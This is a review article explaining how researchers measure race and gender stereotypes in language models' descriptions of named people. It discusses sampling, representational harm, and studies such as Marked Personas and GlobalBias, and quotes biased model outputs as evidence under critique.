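# Asking Language Models to Describe Named People: Encoded Stereotypes and Representational Harm by Race and Gender

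## How a name becomes a description, and what representational harm is

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots run on such models, and so do many tools that translate, summarise or sort documents. If someone gives a model only a person's name and asks what that person is like, the model will usually describe a temperament or a job, and perhaps a religion or a hair colour. Researchers compare these descriptions across many names to learn whether a model links names common among certain groups, such as Black Americans or women, with particular traits, and whether such links harm those groups.

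A *description prompt* is a request or sentence opening that makes a model describe what a person is like. A name is *race- or gender-associated* if most people who have it in some population belong to one racial group or one gender. The name is only a cue, since a particular Jamal may be white and a particular Ashley may be a man. Researchers usually run a *matched-name test*, in which they change only the name in a text and compare the outputs.

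### From the name to the hidden states

A language model might be given the opening "[NAME] is a", with an actual name in the brackets, and asked to continue it. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes what happens next as a loop. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common English name may be a single token while a rarer one is split into several, which complicates comparisons between names. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and the model replaces that number with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 values.

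The vectors then pass through the model's layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to the vector at every position in the text. Attention heads gather information from that position and earlier ones, weighting some more heavily than others, and add the result to the vector. A feed-forward network then works on that one vector alone and adds its own result:

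hidden state after layer *l* = hidden state after layer *l* − 1 + attention's addition + feed-forward addition

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same equation and explains that, because layers add to the vector and never overwrite it, information from early layers carries forward while later layers refine it. The *hidden states* are the vectors at each position after each layer. The *internal representation* of a name is the set of hidden states the model computes for the name's tokens.

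In models of this kind, information flows only from earlier text to later text, so the hidden states at the name depend on the name and whatever came before it, not on the words "is a" that follow. At the final "a", attention can bring in information from the name at every layer. The hidden state there also contains grammatical information, such as the fact that a noun or an adjective should come next. Researchers who examine the model's hidden states therefore have to choose which position to read, and the two can produce different results.

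### From hidden states to text

Only the last layer's hidden state at the last position produces the prediction. The model multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score, z, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summing over every token v

At this point the model has produced only a long list of probabilities, and a separate step picks one token from it. The simplest rule always takes the most probable token. Alternatively, the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.02 comes up about twice in a hundred draws. In an example from slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture, the first rule continues "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling can end in nonsense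 such as "accordion Tuesday gravel". Many systems therefore draw only from the *k* most probable tokens, or from the top tokens that together make up some share of the probability, such as 90% (nucleus sampling). The software also divides every score by a setting called temperature, T, before the softmax. The lower T is, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens.

The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes the next distribution from the longer text, so an early choice affects everything after it. The probability of the continuation "shy librarian" is the probability of "shy" multiplied by the probability of "librarian" given that "shy" is already there. The probability of "librarian" may be quite different after "loud".

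Hidden states, probabilities and sampled text are therefore three separate kinds of evidence, and each step from one to the next loses information. The probability of a word is one number computed from a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a sampled word is one draw from a long list of possible words. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal values, and inspect all three kinds of evidence. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a website or programming interface, which often returns only text.

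### A worked example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose that after "[NAME] is a" a model assigns the word "shy" a probability of 0.020 for one name and 0.008 for another. For this model, this opening and this pair of names, "shy" is 2.5 times as probable after the first name as after the second (0.020 / 0.008). If the researcher read the probabilities directly, the difference is not due to random sampling.

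Even after the first name, the model would produce a word other than "shy" 98% of the time, so the ratio does not mean that it typically describes that person as shy. The gap between the names is 1.2 percentage points, which would be hard to detect from the text alone. In 100 sampled continuations per name, the expected count of "shy" is 2 for the first name and 0.8 for the second, and the chance of not seeing it at all is about 13% and 45%, respectively.

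The ratio also does not carry over unchanged into generated text. If the software always takes the most probable token, "shy" will not appear after either name as long as another word is more probable in both cases. Nucleus sampling might keep "shy" on the list for the first name and cut it for the second, so a word that was 2.5 times as probable after the first name would sometimes follow that name and never follow the second. Setting the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the 2.5 becomes 6.25, and the rescaling then changes the ratio again by an amount that depends on all the other words in both lists.

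Calculating the probabilities also doesn't settle what a difference between them means. The model might assign "quiet" or "reserved" a higher probability after the second name, in which case the two descriptions differ more in vocabulary than in the character they describe. Two names always differ in more than the race or gender that people associate with them, so a pattern has to recur over many names before it is evidence of how the model describes a group. Even then, someone has to argue that calling members of the group shy harms them.

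### What a model has to go on

The links between names and words come from training. In *pretraining*, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each next token. When a prediction is poor, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal values, to make the right token more probable. This process encodes both facts and social regularities. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he": a model trained on many sentences like it may come to link professors with male pronouns only. They also warn that words such as "learn" are a convenient shorthand when applied to a model. Saying that a model "associates" a name with a trait is likewise shorthand for a regularity in its numbers, and doesn't imply belief or ill will.

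A *pretrained language model* continues text, often without following the instructions in it. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity. Developers therefore add *post-training*, in which they train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses where people or other models preferred one, and often on problems with checkable answers. Training on preferences makes the preferred kind of response more likely and the rejected kind less likely, so developers can use it to discourage insults and stereotypes.

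For this reason, researchers usually give a pretrained model the opening of a sentence and a post-trained model a question. In a chat product, the company places its own instructions before the user's question, and these can also change the description.

What lies behind a description also depends on whom the prompt names.

When the named person is famous, pretraining text contains news stories, biographies and gossip about them. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) presents a method that has models generate words directly next to politicians' names. If the words for women differ from those for men, the cause may be a general stereotype, the press coverage of these particular women, or real differences between the people in the sample.

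When a prompt names an unfamiliar person, the model has no record of the individual, only the wording of the prompt and whatever text connects the parts of the name to other people who bear them. Any trait it supplies is a guess, so this kind of prompt comes closest to isolating the associations of the name itself. The line between familiar and unfamiliar people is blurry, though, because a name that a researcher invents often belongs to many real people, some of whom are on the web.

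A prompt that uses a group label, such as "a Black woman", states race and gender outright, so the model does not have to infer them from a name. The relevant text is writing that mentions the group explicitly, which includes stereotypes, complaints about stereotypes, and sociology. Stańczak's thesis also covers this approach, with a method that pairs collected stereotypes with a list of social identities. A model could respond very differently to a group label than to a name most readers would associate with that group, so results from one kind of prompt may not apply to the other.

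### Why names serve as cues

Economists used names as stand-ins for race long before anyone tested them on language models. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They gave a random half of the applicants a name that sounded white, like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and gave the rest one that sounded African-American, like Jamal Jones or Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names, a ratio of 1.50.

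Because names were assigned to the résumés at random, nothing else on the page can explain the gap. Matched-name tests of language models work the same way but can be stricter, since a researcher can run identical text through a model under a thousand names, while an employer who received the same résumé twice would become suspicious.

As with "shy", the ratio sounds larger than the underlying difference of 3.2 percentage points. Employers treated the two groups alike for 88% of the advertisements, usually by calling nobody. They favored white applicants for 8.4% and Black applicants for 3.5%. The difference is still a serious disadvantage to anyone looking for work. Bertrand and Mullainathan calculated that a white name increased callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience did.

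To choose the names, they first used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names that were far more frequent among babies of one race than of the other. Then they surveyed people in public places in Chicago, asking 30 respondents about each name, and dropped the names that people did not readily connect with the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for instance, were distinctively African-American in the birth records, but many respondents did not perceive them that way. A language model may also fail to link a name with the group that birth records show it belongs to, so a researcher has to check this for each model.

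Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote that, strictly speaking, the effects they measured concern the "racial soundingness of names". Some employers may not have noticed the racial cue in a name, and many Black Americans have names without one, so the experiment does not measure how the average Black applicant is treated. They also considered whether employers were reacting to social class, and found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who gave their children that name.

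### Two meanings of "representation"

Computer scientists who study the inside of models use "representation" to mean numbers. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, use it interchangeably with "activations", the values a network computes as it processes a text. The term *internal representation* uses the word in this sense. Scholars of media and culture use "representation" to mean how films, newspapers or search results portray women, Muslims or the poor, and *representational harm* concerns this kind of portrayal.

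The distinction matters because users see a model's text, not its hidden states. A model can represent two names very differently without producing an unfavourable word about either, and a demeaning portrayal is harmful whatever internal representation lies behind it. Researchers have not always kept the two apart. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of which dealt with embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Work on embeddings has found that the vectors for names associated with African Americans lie closer to those for unpleasant words than the vectors for European-American names do. Blodgett and colleagues observe that researchers treat such results as self-evident "racial bias", when they still need to explain who is harmed and how.

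### Stereotypes, bias and harm

A *stereotype* is a belief that members of a social group share certain traits, applied to a person because they belong to that group. *Social bias* in a model means systematic differences in how it treats or portrays social groups. This definition lets one measure bias before deciding whether it is wrong. Others include that judgement in the definition. In her 2017 lecture "The Trouble with Bias", Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, defined bias as a skew that produces a type of harm, according to a summary by Packt Hub. Blodgett and colleagues likewise hold that any analysis of bias is normative, since it counts some behaviour as good and some as harmful. They ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

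Crawford's lecture popularised the distinction between *allocational* and *representational* harms that most of this research still uses. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes her definitions. An allocational harm arises when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", as when a bank's software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm arises when a system helps to "reinforce the subordination of some groups" because of their race, gender or another part of their identity, whether or not anyone loses a resource. Her slide, reproduced in the online primer *Bias I*, describes allocational harms as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and representational harms as long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise.

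One of Crawford's examples was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 report that searching the web for a Black-sounding name tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. The advertisements cause representational harm by portraying Black people as likely criminals. An employer who sees them when looking up an applicant may also hire someone else, which is an allocational harm.

Crawford listed five types of representational harm. Blodgett and colleagues used an overlapping list, which also includes systems working less well for some groups. The examples in the table are invented to show what each type might look like in descriptions of named people.

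| Type | Meaning | Possible form in descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Applying generalisations about a group to its members | Women's names bring caring jobs far more often than men's names do |
| Denigration | Using insulting or demeaning language about a group | A name common in one ethnic group draws an insult |
| Failure of recognition | Erasing a group or denying its members' humanity | The model treats an unfamiliar personal name as a product or a place |
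| Under-representation | Showing a group less often than its real share | Hardly any woman's name comes with the job of engineer |
| Ex-nomination | Treating the dominant group as a norm that needs no mention | Race comes up after Black-associated names and never after white-associated ones |
| Unequal performance | Working less well for some groups | Descriptions of real people contain more errors for one group |

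Readers can recognise an insult in a single description, but they have to compare many descriptions to detect under-representation, ex-nomination and most stereotyping. There is nothing wrong with describing one woman as a nurse, for example. Classifications of these harms also differ. Blodgett and colleagues count only negative generalisations as stereotyping, while the broader definition includes flattering ones, such as a talent for mathematics. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps Crawford's two main classes but adds unequal performance as a third, called quality-of-service harms.

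Researchers have often justified work on stereotypes by pointing to lost jobs. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, and only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. The papers typically speculated about an effect on résumé screening without testing for one. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms matter in their own right, because people use language to label groups and pass on beliefs about them, and those beliefs help keep some groups below others. If they are right, a demeaning description can do harm even when no employer is involved, though researchers have yet to show which descriptions do so and who has to read them for the harm to occur.

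Researchers disagree about what descriptions of named people can establish. Some argue that descriptions reveal encoded stereotypes, because if changing only the name changes the traits, the model has learned a link between those traits and a group. Critics respond that a name also signals other attributes, such as age, class and religion, so a difference between two names need not come from race or gender. Other researchers prefer to examine internal representations directly, because the text also depends on sampling and post-training. Still others hold that harm depends on who uses a model, for what purpose and with what effect on people, and that it should be studied in real use.

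## The case that descriptions reveal encoded stereotypes

An unfamiliar first name gives a model no facts about the person. If the model still consistently assigns different traits to two sets of names in a matched-name test, across enough names and samples to rule out chance, the difference must come from training. The model may have learned it from text about people with those names or from text about the group it associates with the names.

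An open-ended request to describe a named person can bring up stereotypes that the researcher never thought of, and it also works on closed models.

The experiments behind this view show convincingly that models have learned links between groups and traits, but less convincingly that those links amount to stereotypes. The earliest experiments also did not use names.

### Regard

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) was an early systematic study of bias in open-ended text. The researchers wrote ten sentence openings, of which five were about how the person was regarded, such as "XYZ was known for", and five were about the person's job, such as "XYZ worked as" or "XYZ earned money by". They replaced XYZ with "The woman", "The man", "The Black person", "The White person", "The gay person" or "The straight person". They then had two pretrained models, the small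 version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and an older Google model called LM_1B, finish the sentences.

Some continuations were plainly offensive. The medium-sized GPT-2 continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute under the name of Hariya". Counting such cases required a score, and the usual one, sentiment, was unsuitable because it measures how positive or negative the wording is overall. Two popular sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. A sentence can also have negative sentiment but make the person look good, as in "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone". Sheng and colleagues introduced *regard*, which measures how positively or negatively a sentence leads readers to see the group it mentions.

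Three people labelled each of 360 generated sentences for sentiment and for regard, with "XYZ" in place of the group. The two sets of labels correlated at 0.95 for the openings about respect but only 0.70 for those about jobs, where neutral wording can describe a despised occupation. Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier on 212 of the sentences and used it to score 500 new continuations for each group and type of opening. In GPT-2's sentences about jobs, regard was more often negative for women than for men, for Black people than for white people, and for gay people than for straight people. In its sentences about respect, the gaps for race and sexual orientation were in the same direction, but regard was more often negative for men than for women. LM_1B's gaps were smaller overall.

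The classifier correctly labeled about 78% of the sentences in a 30-sentence test set, so small gaps in its scores mean little. The prompts also used group labels instead of names.

### Marked Personas

Later models, after post-training, wrote far more politely, and a score that detects descriptions of people as pimps or prostitutes would have missed most of the differences in how they described different groups. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) looked for the words that distinguish one group's descriptions from another's, whether or not the words are unkind.

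The method takes its name from *markedness*, a term in linguistics. For example, English marks a plural noun with an -s and leaves the singular bare. Social categories can follow the same pattern. American writers often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is white. Cheng and colleagues treated "white" and "man" as the unmarked defaults and compared the other groups with them.

In the first step, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote *personas*, short descriptions of imagined people, in response to prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts used six wordings and covered 15 groups, combining each of five racial or ethnic categories with woman, man and nonbinary person. Each model wrote 15 personas for each wording and group, for a total of 2,700.

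The second step picks out the distinguishing words with a formula that Monroe and colleagues published in 2008 under the name Fightin' Words. Researchers use it for many kinds of text; *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016), for example, applied it to language associated with male and female game streamers. For a word *w* and two sets of texts, the weighted log-odds ratio is:

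δ(w) = log [(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log [(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the sets' total word counts; α is the word's count in a background collection, and α₀ is the size of that collection. Each fraction is the word's odds, its count divided by the count of all other words. The background counts pull both fractions towards the word's ordinary frequency, so a few chance occurrences of a rare word do not look important. Cheng and colleagues used the other personas in their dataset as the background.

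The last part of the calculation divides δ by an estimate of its standard deviation. *InsideOut* (2025), a study of interview scripts written by language models, uses the common estimate:

z(w) = δ(w) / √[1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)]

In an invented example, two sets of text have 10,000 words each and the background has 20,000. If "resilient" appears 30 times in the first set, 10 times in the second and 20 times in the background, δ is 0.51 and z is 2.2. If a rarer word appears 3 times in the first set, once in the second and twice in the background, δ is also 0.51, but z is only 0.7.

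Cheng and colleagues kept words with a z-score above 1.96. For a combined group such as Black women, a word had to pass this threshold in two comparisons, one with the white personas and one with the men's personas. About one word in forty would pass a single comparison by chance, so a long list is bound to include some words by chance. But two other methods of finding distinctive words produced substantially overlapping lists, so the main patterns are unlikely to be due to chance.

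The words that distinguished personas of Black women included "strength", "resilience" and "crown". Asian women's personas stood out for "petite", "delicate" and "silky", Latina women's for "vibrant" and "curvaceous", Middle Eastern personas for "religious" and "headscarf", and White personas for "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". None of the top words had negative sentiment.

Cheng and colleagues argue that such words do harm anyway. Portraying Black women as endlessly resilient makes hardship look normal, and researchers have linked the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress and poor health. Cheng and colleagues also suspect that some words come from attempts to correct bias. GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, which implies that independence in a woman needs pointing out. These arguments draw on research into how stereotypes affect people's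 lives, and the experiment did not measure how the personas affected readers.

### Comparison with human writers

People write stereotyped descriptions too, so Cheng and colleagues checked whether the models wrote more of them. They used texts from an earlier study in which Black and white Americans had described themselves, both as they were and as if they were of another race. They then counted words from two published lists of stereotyped attributes, one for Black people and one for white people. Words from the lists made up a larger share of the models' personas than of the human texts.

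This result depends heavily on a few words. The models used only the positive or neutral-sounding words on the Black list, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "criminal", "poor" or "lazy". The human writers used a wider range. GPT-3.5 used more words from the Black list in its white personas than in its Black ones, because it described white people as tall and athletic too. Counting words from a list cannot distinguish a racial stereotype from a habit of describing everyone as athletic. Cheng and colleagues took this anomaly as a reason to prefer their own method, which needs no list.

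*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), a smaller study, supports the same conclusion using readers' judgments instead of word counts. Participants compared ten personas written by a language model with ten written by experts in human-computer interaction who had little experience of writing personas. They found the model's personas clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical.

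### From group labels to names

Like Sheng and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues stated the group in the prompt. If a prompt tells a model to be "an Asian woman" and mentions nothing else, it is reasonable for the model to write about being Asian and being a woman. A name leaves more room for other subjects.

To test how much this matters, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, repeated the word comparison on five open-weight models with different cues, including labels such as "a Hispanic woman" and titles with surnames such as "Ms. Garcia". In every model, names produced fewer distinguishing words than labels did. In one case, when asked to think of a Hispanic person, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote 69.5% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English if the prompt used a label, and none if it used a surname.

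Names may evoke weaker stereotypes than labels do, or the models may not have associated the names with the intended race. Lutz and colleagues report that some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe French people, such as a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris. Either way, results obtained with labels do not carry over to names, so conclusions about names need experiments that use names.

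### GlobalBias and the probability of a descriptor

Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke ran such experiments on a large scale in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (2024). Their dataset, GlobalBias, has 400 first names, ten for each of 40 groups. Each group combines a gender with one of 20 ethnicities, as in "Chinese Female" or "Nordic Male".

Siddique and colleagues took about 35,000 first names from a database that labels over two million names by ethnicity and gender. An OpenAI model turned each name into an embedding, and a clustering program grouped similar embeddings. The researchers then drew names at random from clusters in which more than half the names belonged to the same group. This favours names that a model already sorts by group, so the results may exaggerate the differences that would appear with more typical names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes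 When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) swapped names in short biographies and had 19 newer models judge the people described. Like Siddique and colleagues, it selected names using a model's embeddings, keeping the most distinctive ones.

The first GlobalBias experiment measures probabilities and generates no text. Siddique and colleagues collected 730 descriptors, such as "good at math", "shy" and "terrorist", and put every name and descriptor into three sentence templates, which gave 876,000 sentences. For each sentence they calculated the *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds the text likely:

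PPL = exp[−(1/m) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)], summing over the sentence's m tokens

If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, for instance, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 1/0.25, or 4.

The calculation covers the whole sentence, including the name, so a rare name raises the perplexity of every sentence in which it appears. To correct for this, Siddique and colleagues defined an adjusted perplexity, APX:

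APX = PPL for this group and descriptor × (the group's mean PPL / the mean PPL of all groups)

The printed formula seems to do the opposite of what they intended. Suppose the mean over all groups is 100, and one group has rare names and a mean of 200. A descriptor with a perplexity of 200 is then ordinary for that group. Dividing by the ratio of 200 to 100 would lower it to 100, level with the other groups, but the formula multiplies, which raises it to 400. The mistake may be only in the printed formula and not in the actual calculation, since the adjustment did improve the results of a validation test.

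In that test, Siddique and colleagues took 44 descriptors that people in an earlier survey had given as stereotypes of one of four groups, and checked how often the right group had the lowest score. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Across seven models, plain perplexity was right between 25.0% and 45.5% of the time, and APX, the adjusted measure, between 36.4% and 50.0%. APX therefore did better than chance, but even at its best it missed half of the reported stereotypes.

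### What the probabilities linked to each group

Siddique and colleagues then scored all 730 descriptors with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and linked a descriptor to a group if the group's score was low enough to be significant at the 1% level. This test linked Arab men's names to "Muslim", "extremist" and "terrorist", Chinese women's to "quiet" and "good at math", Japanese women's to "shy" and "cute", and Hispanic men's to "macho". These are familiar stereotypes, and associating ordinary Arab names with terrorism is demeaning by almost any standard.

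The experiment linked 147 descriptors, or 20.1%, to at least one group. That total is not evidence of bias, because chance alone could have linked more. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, a descriptor has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of passing the 1% threshold for at least one of the 40 groups. The specific links are evidence of bias, because chance is very unlikely to have matched "Hindu" with both Indian groups, "Buddhist" with both Thai groups and "Jewish" with both Israeli groups.

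Other links are harder to read as stereotypes. The full list links Indian women's names to 26 descriptors, including "married", "unmarried" and "single", and both "uneducated" and "well educated". English women's names are linked to both "pro-choice" and "pro-life". English men's names are linked to "murderer", "felon" and "child predator", which few people would call stereotypes of the English. A model that had learned a stereotype of Indian women as uneducated should not also link them to "well educated". More likely, Llama 3 associates these names with a subject, such as education or marriage, or the adjustment left some groups with low scores for many descriptors at once.

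### Character profiles from four models

In the second experiment, Siddique and colleagues gave lists of the GlobalBias names to Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, and asked for character profiles for an educational game. Each profile had to include personality traits, faults, hobbies, a job, physical features, social class, sexual orientation and religion. The prompt also asked the models to treat all names the same and to avoid stereotypes and clichés. They ran the full set of names three times, which produced 1,200 profiles per model.

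Claude 3 Opus described Kazuyo, from the list of Japanese women's names, as a calm, wise and observant 45-year-old librarian. She is petite and shy, follows Shinto, and enjoys origami, tea ceremonies and bonsai gardening. The name very likely influenced this description.

To measure the pattern across all the profiles, Siddique and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a support vector machine, on 70% of them and tested whether it could identify the group described in each of the rest. If a language model described every group alike, the classifier would do no better than chance.

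| Correct guesses of | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group (out of 40) | 33.3% | 26.4% | 21.7% | 18.3% | 2.5% |
| Ethnicity (out of 20) | 38.6% | 36.1% | 32.2% | 30.6% | 5% |
| Gender (out of 2) | 93.9% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 50% |

The classifier identified GPT-4o's groups at 13 times the chance rate, although it was wrong about two profiles in three. The profiles therefore differed by group despite the instruction to avoid stereotypes. The instruction may have reduced the differences, but Siddique and colleagues did not report a run without it.

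The way Siddique and colleagues split the data may have raised the classifier's accuracy. They report balancing the training and test sets by group, but don't mention keeping each name's three profiles per model together. If one of Kazuyo's profiles was in the training set and another in the test set, the classifier could have succeeded by recognising what the model tends to write for Kazuyo, without learning anything about Japanese women in general. Holding out whole names would be a fairer test. The models also received names in lists, so the profile for one name could influence the next, for example if the model avoided giving two characters the same job.

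### Distinguishable profiles and stereotyped ones

Siddique and colleagues use the classifier's accuracy to measure stereotyping, reasoning that profiles are more stereotyped when groups are easier to tell apart. To find out which details identified a group, they removed one feature at a time and ran the classifier again. Removing religion reduced accuracy on ethnicity the most for every model, by 6.4 to 11.4 percentage points. For gender, removing height reduced accuracy the most, by 4.7 to 10.0 points.

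Women are shorter than men on average, so a model that makes its female characters shorter is reflecting a real difference. Most people in Thailand are Buddhist, so making a character with a Thai name Buddhist is neither insulting nor wrong. The features that most resemble stereotypes contributed little to the classifier's accuracy. Removing personality traits or jobs changed accuracy on the 40 groups by less than two points for all four models. This test may understate their contribution, because the classifier can rely on other features that carry the same information. Even so, the classifier might have sorted the profiles nearly as well if every character had had the same personality and job.

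Siddique and colleagues reply that profiles which keep giving a group the same religion reduce its members to a few fixed characteristics, and may marginalise people whose names suggest one faith but who hold another. The concern is reasonable, but classifier accuracy can't settle it. A model that made 90% of its Thai characters Buddhist would roughly reflect the population, while one that made all of them Buddhist would leave out Thai Muslims and Christians, and the classifier would do well in both cases. Telling the two apart requires comparing the profiles with real proportions, which the experiment does not do.

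The lists of distinguishing words raise a similar problem. Siddique and colleagues found these words with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of word frequencies differ. In GPT-4o's profiles, "blonde" distinguishes Nordic women, but also Turkish, Arab and Greek men. GPT-4o may have given these men blond hair to avoid a cliché, or the word may be unusually rare in their profiles, since the divergence counts a gap in either direction. A classifier could use both patterns, but only one of them resembles a stereotype.

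They also conclude that larger models stereotype more, but their four models come from three developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of theirs. Lutz and colleagues offer some support. In their study, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B produced the most distinguishing words, and the much smaller OLMo 2 7B produced the fewest. But these models also differ in training data and post-training, so size may not be the cause.

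### The claim that representations and outputs agree

Siddique and colleagues' most ambitious conclusion is that bias "stays consistent" between a model's internal representations and its text. If that were true in general, anyone could learn what a model encodes by reading its descriptions.

Their evidence is a comparison of five words for religions. "Jewish", "Hindu", "Shinto" and "Buddhist" were associated with the same groups in the profiles as in the perplexity experiment. "Muslim" matched only in part: it was associated with Arab and Turkish men in the profiles, but with Arab men and women in the perplexity results. Agreement is easiest to find for religious words because some names, such as those common in Israel or India, are strongly tied to a faith in the real world, so agreement on "shy" or "dishonest" would have been more informative.

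The two sets of results also came from different models. Llama 3 70B wrote the profiles, while the perplexities came from Llama 3 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters and its own hidden states. The comparison shows that two related models link the same faiths to the same names.

A deeper problem is that perplexity is calculated from token probabilities and does not measure internal representations. Siddique and colleagues call it a proxy, but a model's hidden states could encode an association that does not affect the probability of these particular sentences. Their experiments compare two kinds of output and do not establish whether either matches the associations in the hidden states.

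### Direction and prominence

Any reading of descriptions as stereotypes also needs to separate whether a description presents someone as high or low on a trait from how much of the description concerns that trait. For example, Americans rate both nurses and doctors as high in warmth and competence on numerical scales, but when describing them in their own words, they mostly use words about warmth for nurses and words about competence for doctors.

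Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, call the first property *direction*. It measures whether the traits are warm or cold, or competent or incompetent, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second, *representativeness*, measures how prominent warmth or competence is in the portrayal, as the share of listed traits that concern that dimension, from 0 to 1.

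A single score isn't enough to compare descriptions, because two that emphasise different traits can score the same. Suppose a model lists eight warm traits and two competent ones for one name, and two warm traits and eight competent ones for another. Every trait is favourable, so both names get the top score for direction on both dimensions, and a sentiment program might rate them equally, even though the first description is mostly about kindness and the second mostly about ability.

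Nicolas and Caliskan asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to list 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of 87 social categories. Direction explained only about 5% of the variation in prominence for warmth and 6% for competence. They repeated the exercise with surnames common among Asian, Hispanic and white Americans. The averages for the surnames are below.

| Surnames | Warmth: direction | Warmth: prominence | Competence: direction | Competence: prominence |
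|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Hispanic | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| White | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

Hispanic and white surnames had similarly high direction scores for competence, with no statistically significant difference. But competence made up 31% of the traits for Hispanic surnames and 43% for white ones, a significant difference. An audit that checked only whether ChatGPT called people competent or incompetent would have missed this gap.

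The distinction helps explain why the earlier studies can seem to disagree. Regard measures direction, and it works well on a model that openly insults people, for example by calling them pimps. The word comparison in Marked Personas is closer to a measure of prominence. "Strength" is a compliment, but it stands out in descriptions of Black women because the models mention it much more often for them than for white people or men. A model could pass a test of regard and still use a single theme throughout its descriptions of one group.

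The case for treating direction and prominence as separate properties is weaker for names than for categories, though. With surnames, direction explained 37% of the variation in prominence for warmth and 27% for competence in ChatGPT's lists. The main prompt also asked what most Americans would think, so some answers may report a stereotype that ChatGPT would not apply to a named person if asked directly. Nicolas and Caliskan state that their conclusions held with a more direct question. When they replaced surnames with category terms, gaps between groups sometimes changed, and they suggest that surnames may be more confounded by associations unrelated to the category.

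## The case that a name signals more than race and gender

Nicolas and Caliskan suspect that surnames carry unrelated associations, and the same concern applies to first names. Names that people associate with different races or genders usually also differ in how common they are, when they were fashionable, how they are spelled, which celebrities have them, and how well off the parents who choose them tend to be. A matched-name test can show that swapping the names changed the description, but not which of these differences was responsible.

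Some of these signals are very hard to separate. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) put different names on otherwise identical job, loan and medical files, and checked how the names were perceived. The intended race was recognisable almost every time, but perceived social class varied with it. They therefore treat any gap in their results as a response to everything a name signals, not to race alone. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) likewise warns that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute".

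### Famous namesakes

The clearest early evidence for the objection concerns celebrities. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) studied pretrained models from 2018 and 2019, including four sizes of GPT-2, and first tested which word they predicted after a first name. After "Donald" alone, the largest GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the probability was 99.0%, which is reasonable. But it was still 34.1% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", where the name is unlikely to refer to the president.

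The effect depended on a model's training data. GPT-2, trained on web pages, often completed first names with the surnames of people in the news. The original GPT, trained on fiction, rarely did, and a model trained on Wikipedia tended to use those of historical figures.

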